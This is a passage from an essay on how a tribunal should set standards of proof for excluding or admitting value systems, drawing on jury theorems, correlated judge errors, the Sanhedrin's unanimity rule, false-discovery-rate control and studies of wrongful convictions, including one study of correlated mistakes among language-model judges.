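The harms of wrongful exclusions may not simply add up either. Suppose an ordinary wrongful exclusion is as bad as a wrongful inclusion, so the threshold for exclusion is 50 percent. Suppose also that several systems share an insight worth nine times as much as any one of them. Wrongly excluding one does little extra harm while others remain, but wrongly excluding the last is ten times as bad as an ordinary wrongful exclusion, which raises its threshold to 91 percent. The tribunal should therefore demand more proof as the holders of a view become rarer, though judges who fail to see the insight won't know that they are about to lose it.

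### Judges who make the same mistake

These calculations treat each mistake as independent of the others, which is doubtful when the same judges, or judges from the same culture, decide every case. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that they share a moral blind spot and condemn every acceptable system they meet, and that otherwise they make no mistakes. For 100 acceptable systems, the results are:

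| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful exclusions | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | practically zero | 1% |

If the costs of errors simply add together, the two columns are equally bad. If ten systems share a valuable insight, the shared blind spot is far worse, because it has a 1 percent chance of eliminating all ten. But if one abhorrent system could ruin everything, it is better for wrongful inclusions to happen together, because a hundred would do no more damage than one.

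Adding judges is one possible remedy. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, and is almost certain to be right if the group is large enough. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right 98 percent of the time. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem requires that the judges be equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent of each other, and that each choose exactly one of two options.

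There must also be a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Some people deny that moral questions have one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that this doesn't require moral truths independent of human beings. A standard that a society had constructed before the vote would be enough.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Secret ballots stop judges from copying each other, but judges can still make the same mistake because they share a language, a method or a misleading witness. Dietrich and List say in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is arguably true of every courtroom. If the evidence or the judges' shared background points the wrong way in 10 percent of cases, no number of judges can get more than 90 percent of cases right. In those cases, a bigger panel is more likely to be wrong than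 a smaller one.

Even a modest correlation between judges' votes removes most of the benefit of having many judges. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that if the correlation between any two votes is 0.1, a thousand judges are worth about ten independent ones.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared mistakes among 28 language models on tasks such as judging whether evidence supported a claim. The underlying tendency to err had a correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. In their simplest mathematical model, if each judge is right 80 percent of the time, a majority vote among infinitely many judges with that correlation would still be wrong in about 14 percent of cases. Asking the same language model repeatedly brought almost no improvement. A tribunal that sends a verdict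 back to the same panel for confirmation may learn just as little, though nobody has measured how strongly human judges' mistakes about value systems would be correlated.

*More, better or different?* (2024) examines whether choosing jurors with different basic moral foundations could reduce the correlation. The idea is promising for a tribunal, as long as the new judges are also competent. A fanatic would add a different point of view but would probably make the verdicts worse.

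### When everyone agrees

A shared fault can also make unanimous verdicts suspicious. Besides police line-ups, *Too good to be true* considers the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where 23 judges heard ordinary capital cases. A conviction required at least 13 votes, but if all 23 judges voted to convict, the defendant went free.

The article models this rule by supposing that half of defendants are guilty and that an honest judge votes to convict 75 percent of guilty defendants and 14 percent of innocent ones. If 1 percent of trials are biased, so that each judge votes to convict 95 percent of the time whatever the truth, the probability of guilt is:

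| Votes to convict | Probability of guilt | With the judges' error rates swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 99% | 99.7% |
| 22 | 79% | 97% |
| 23 | 59% | 92% |

The error rates come from a study of American juries by Bruce Spencer. The last column matters because Zalman and Norris report those rates the other way round, with 25 percent of innocent defendants convicted and 14 percent of guilty ones acquitted. Unanimity is still weaker evidence than a vote with one dissenter, but the drop is much smaller. According to the article, its exact figures are probably not right, partly because judges talk to each other.

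Unanimity is suspicious only when honest judges would often disagree. If each judge recognised 99.9 percent of abhorrent systems, as they might when a group openly announces plans for torture, a unanimous verdict would be more than 99 percent likely to be right. A tribunal shouldn't copy the Sanhedrin's rule exactly, because one judge could then vote for inclusion just to make an exclusion valid. It could instead ask judges from a different tradition to examine the case when a unanimous verdict is surprising.

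### Avoiding any mistake or limiting their share

Scientists who test thousands of hypotheses at once also accumulate mistakes, and they have two main ways to deal with them.

Familywise error control limits the chance of making even one false finding. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any wrongful exclusion below 5 percent over 1,000 decisions, a tribunal could allow each acceptable system only a 0.005 percent chance of exclusion. With a d′ of 2, it would exclude about 3 percent of abhorrent systems, compared with 64 percent if it made only one decision. Over a million decisions, it would exclude about one abhorrent system in 2,300.

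In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced a method for limiting the false discovery rate, the average share of findings that are false. Suppose a tribunal examines 1,000 value systems and wants no more than a tenth of its exclusions, on average, to be wrongful. It ranks the systems from the strongest evidence of abhorrence to the weakest. It may exclude the top 50 if at most 0.5 percent of acceptable systems would have evidence against them as strong as that against the fiftieth. Even if all 1,000 were acceptable, only about five would look that bad by chance, which is a tenth of 50. The tribunal applies the same test to lists of other lengths and excludes the longest list that passes.

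Limiting the share of mistakes suits exclusion better, because one wrongful exclusion is usually a limited loss and excluding almost nothing has victims too. But the share is an average, so clear cases can offset weak ones. A tribunal that excluded 90 certainly abhorrent systems could add 20 that were only 50 percent likely to be abhorrent and still expect only one exclusion in eleven to be wrongful. With a cost ratio of ten, those 20 exclusions would do far more harm than good. Applying the 91 percent threshold to each system separately prevents this.

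Familywise control makes more sense for admissions when a single abhorrent system could ruin everything. If each claimant has a 1 percent chance of being abhorrent, keeping the chance of ruin below 5 percent means admitting only five systems instead of 99. The expected value of the future then falls from about 37 to 4.8, which is a lot to give up for safety unless a few systems are nearly as good as many.

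Neither method protects against a shared blind spot, because the judges would be wrong about how often acceptable systems look abhorrent.

### One death sentence in 24

American death penalty cases show what share of convictions can be wrong even under a strict standard of proof. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) studied the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004. Courts or officials had cleared 117 of them, or 1.6 percent. That figure understates the share who were wrongly convicted, because many prisoners leave death row for a life sentence, after which few lawyers or judges keep looking for mistakes. These prisoners are exonerated at about an eighth of the rate of those still facing execution.

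Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. They estimated the share of prisoners who would have been cleared if everyone had stayed under threat of execution for about 21 years. The estimate was 4.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 percent. If a tenth of the people cleared were really guilty, it would fall to 3.7 percent. Gross and colleagues still consider 4.1 percent conservative, because some innocent prisoners are never cleared and because courts tend to move doubtful cases off death row.

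At that rate, about 300 of the 7,482 were innocent, or roughly one in 24. This is well below the one in eleven that a 91 percent threshold allows. The low rate doesn't show that jurors applied such a threshold, since it could be an average of many clear cases and a smaller group of people convicted on much weaker evidence.

The Death Penalty Information Center, which now counts 202 exonerations from death row, still uses the 4.1 percent estimate. Gross and colleagues warn against applying it to other crimes, where estimates vary enormously. In *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?*, Cassell disputes the usual range of 1 to 4 percent for violent crime and estimates a rate between 0.016 and 0.062 percent. Zalman and Norris object that Cassell's estimate rests largely on assumptions.

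Better evidence comes from Virginia, where a laboratory analyst had kept biological samples from sexual assault cases between 1973 and 1987. A 2017 Urban Institute report, based on DNA tests and court records, put the rate of wrongful conviction at up to 11.6 percent. If the true rate was close to that, more than one in eleven of these convictions was wrong, so the courts either accepted less than 91 percent certainty or were much too confident in their evidence.
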